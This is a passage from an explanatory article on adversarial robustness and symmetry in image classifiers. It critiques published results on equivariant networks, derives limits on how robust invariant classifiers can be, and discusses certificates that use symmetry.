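The proof works because a classifier cannot find the strong feature among the weak ones. The strong feature's value is close to 1 or −1, and the weak features are noise with a standard deviation of 1. An object in a photograph is usually easier to find because its parts have recognisable shapes wherever they are. Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple distributions are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

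In their experiments the conflict was much milder. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could use either a perturbation of up to 4/255 or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels, whichever worked on each image. Against this attacker, a network trained only on perturbations was right 8.7% of the time, and one trained only on rotations and shifts was never right. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised accuracy to 65.7%. If the two goals did not conflict, the best possible accuracy would have been 71.0%, which the first network reached against perturbations alone. On MNIST, the same training gave 83.8%, compared with a best possible 91.4%.

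Robustness to either attack did not guarantee robustness to a mixture of the two. The attacker could, for example, use half of the permitted rotation and shift together with half of the permitted perturbation. When the attacker used the most damaging mixture for each image, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also trained networks against several such threats at once. Its best method did worse than specialised networks in every setting except one that combined perturbations with movements.

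### A robust network without adversarial training?

Wang and colleagues built networks in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns, and trained them without adversarial images. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of their ten-layer network with that of an adversarially trained standard network. The attack is PGD with an L-infinity limit.

| Network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
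|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation-equivariant, no adversarial training | 65.0% | 58.9% | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| standard, adversarial training | 67.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 42.1% |

These results would be remarkable if they held up. A limit of 0.03 is close to 8/255, at which the ordinary VGG16 in Kamath and colleagues' tests was right 0.05% of the time. The results also contrast with those of Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, whose pixel attacks fooled a ResNet with group convolution almost completely.

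Wang and colleagues ran only FGSM and PGD. The results pass two basic checks, since PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM and accuracy falls as the limit grows, reaching 12.5% at 0.10. But an attack that is only partly effective would also pass both. The paper does not appear to give the number or size of the PGD steps, so it is hard to judge whether the attack had converged. A gradient-free attack would be a useful check, as would transferring perturbations from another network.

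The results look less secure in light of another experiment, in which Wang and colleagues added equivariant branches to the first layer only. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network with both a rotation branch and a scale branch was the most robust of five designs. They then attacked images that already had blur, noise, fog or other corruptions, with a limit of 0.01. This network's average accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for a standard network and 13.6% for one with only the rotation branch. That mild corruptions changed the ranking this much suggests symmetry is not a general source of robustness.

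Their theory doesn't explain the results either. It uses the gradient law in the first section to show that if a network is equivariant to quarter turns, the gradient of the score margin has the same norm at all four orientations of an image. But equal gradients need not be small, and a network can be equally fragile at every orientation. For example, the two-pixel score a + b − 2.99 is invariant to flips. At both (2, 1) and (1, 2), the score is 0.01 and its gradient is (1, 1), so lowering each pixel by slightly more than 0.005 changes the label of either image.

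Wang and colleagues estimate robustness with CLEVER, which divides the score margin by the largest gradient norm near the image. Symmetry makes this ratio the same for every orientation but doesn't make it larger.

According to a second theorem, an equivariant network's gradient changes little when a perturbation moves an image along its orbit rather than off it. But an image's orbit under quarter turns consists of four separate images, with no path of small changes between them. Every small perturbation of an ordinary image therefore moves it off its orbit, where, according to the proof itself, symmetry puts no limit on the gradient.

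Wang and colleagues also report that ten-layer networks were 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate under PGD than four-layer ones at moderate perturbation limits. Both use equivariant convolutions throughout, so something besides symmetry must account for the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefits of symmetry build up from layer to layer, but the equality of gradient norms holds at any depth.

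### How much robustness must invariance cost?

A given set of images puts an exact limit on how much robustness an invariant classifier has to give up. Suppose x and z are images from different classes. A classifier can label both correctly under every perturbation of size up to r only if x and z are more than 2r apart. Otherwise the image halfway between them would need both labels.

A classifier that is invariant to quarter turns must also give every rotated copy of x the same label as x, and be equally robust at each copy. So z must be more than 2r away from x and its three rotated copies. Invariance therefore lowers the limit on r from half the distance between z and x to half the distance between z and the nearest of these four images.

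A simple classifier can reach this limit by comparing its input with every known image in every orientation and returning the label of the closest match. It is exactly invariant to quarter turns because giving two images the same quarter turn does not change the distance between them.

The unavoidable loss of robustness from invariance can be small, as the white and black dots that Singla and colleagues used show. Without invariance, r can be almost 1. A shift-invariant classifier must also separate a white dot at one position from a black dot at another. Those images are √2 apart, so r can be at most 0.71, which the network that compared maximum values reached.

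If the images of each class already appear in every orientation, as cells do under a microscope, invariance has no downside by this measure. It probably has little downside for ordinary photographs too. At a limit of 8/255, the condition fails only if one photograph, in some orientation, matches a photograph from another class to within 16/255 at every pixel. Two pictures of different things will rarely be that similar. The losses that Kamath and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 therefore more likely come from how networks learn than from a conflict between the two goals.

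The same argument gives no reason to expect a benefit. It bounds how robust an invariant classifier can be, but a trained network may be much less robust than that.

### Too much invariance

Handwritten digits can fail the condition, because an upside-down 6 can look exactly like a 9. A classifier that is invariant to half turns then gives both digits the same label, so it gets one of them wrong even without an attack.

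Here the prediction stays the same when the correct label changes, which is the reverse of the fault that ordinary adversarial examples exploit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), showed that this problem also occurs beyond flips and rotations. For almost any MNIST or ImageNet image, they could change the content that determines the class without changing the network's internal activations.

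Defences against pixel perturbations can make this fault worse. An L2 limit of 3 lets an attacker turn nine pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white, which may be enough to add a short stroke and make it a different digit. A network that keeps its label under every perturbation within that limit counts as robust on the image but mislabels the new digit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that training a network to resist one kind of error can make it more prone to the other.

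A fooling rate cannot detect this fault, because it measures only how often the predicted label changes. Accuracy under attack usually misses it too, because the standard test is scored as if the correct label stayed the same under every permitted perturbation. To find the fault, someone has to look at the altered images and decide what they show.

### Certificates that use symmetry

Exact invariance has one clear benefit for robustness: it extends a proof for one image to its whole orbit. Suppose a certificate shows that a classifier's label stays the same within an L2 distance R of the image x. If the classifier is invariant to a group of flips and quarter turns, the label is also certain for every image z that satisfies

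min over T in the group of ‖Tz − x‖ ≤ R.

For example, suppose the two-pixel image (2, 1) has a certified radius of 0.3. The image (1.1, 2.1) is 1.42 away, outside that radius. Flipping it gives (2.1, 1.1), which is only 0.14 away, so the certificate covers it. The certificate can likewise hold after a rotation followed by a small perturbation, even when many pixel values change a lot.

Schuchardt and Günnemann developed this idea in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022). Randomised smoothing suits it because flipping Gaussian noise or rotating it by a quarter turn gives noise that is just as likely, so if the original classifier is invariant, the smoothed one is too.

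Extending a certificate to an orbit doesn't increase R, so it doesn't prove that an attacker needs a larger pixel perturbation. Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived certificates that can give stronger guarantees. The usual radius has to hold for every classifier with the same vote shares, and the worst case is a classifier with a straight decision boundary. Many straight boundaries, such as that of the two-pixel score 3a − b − 1.5, are not symmetric, so an invariant classifier cannot have them, and ruling them out can strengthen the guarantee. In practical cases, however, Schuchardt and Günnemann found that the simpler orbit-based method came close to these certificates.
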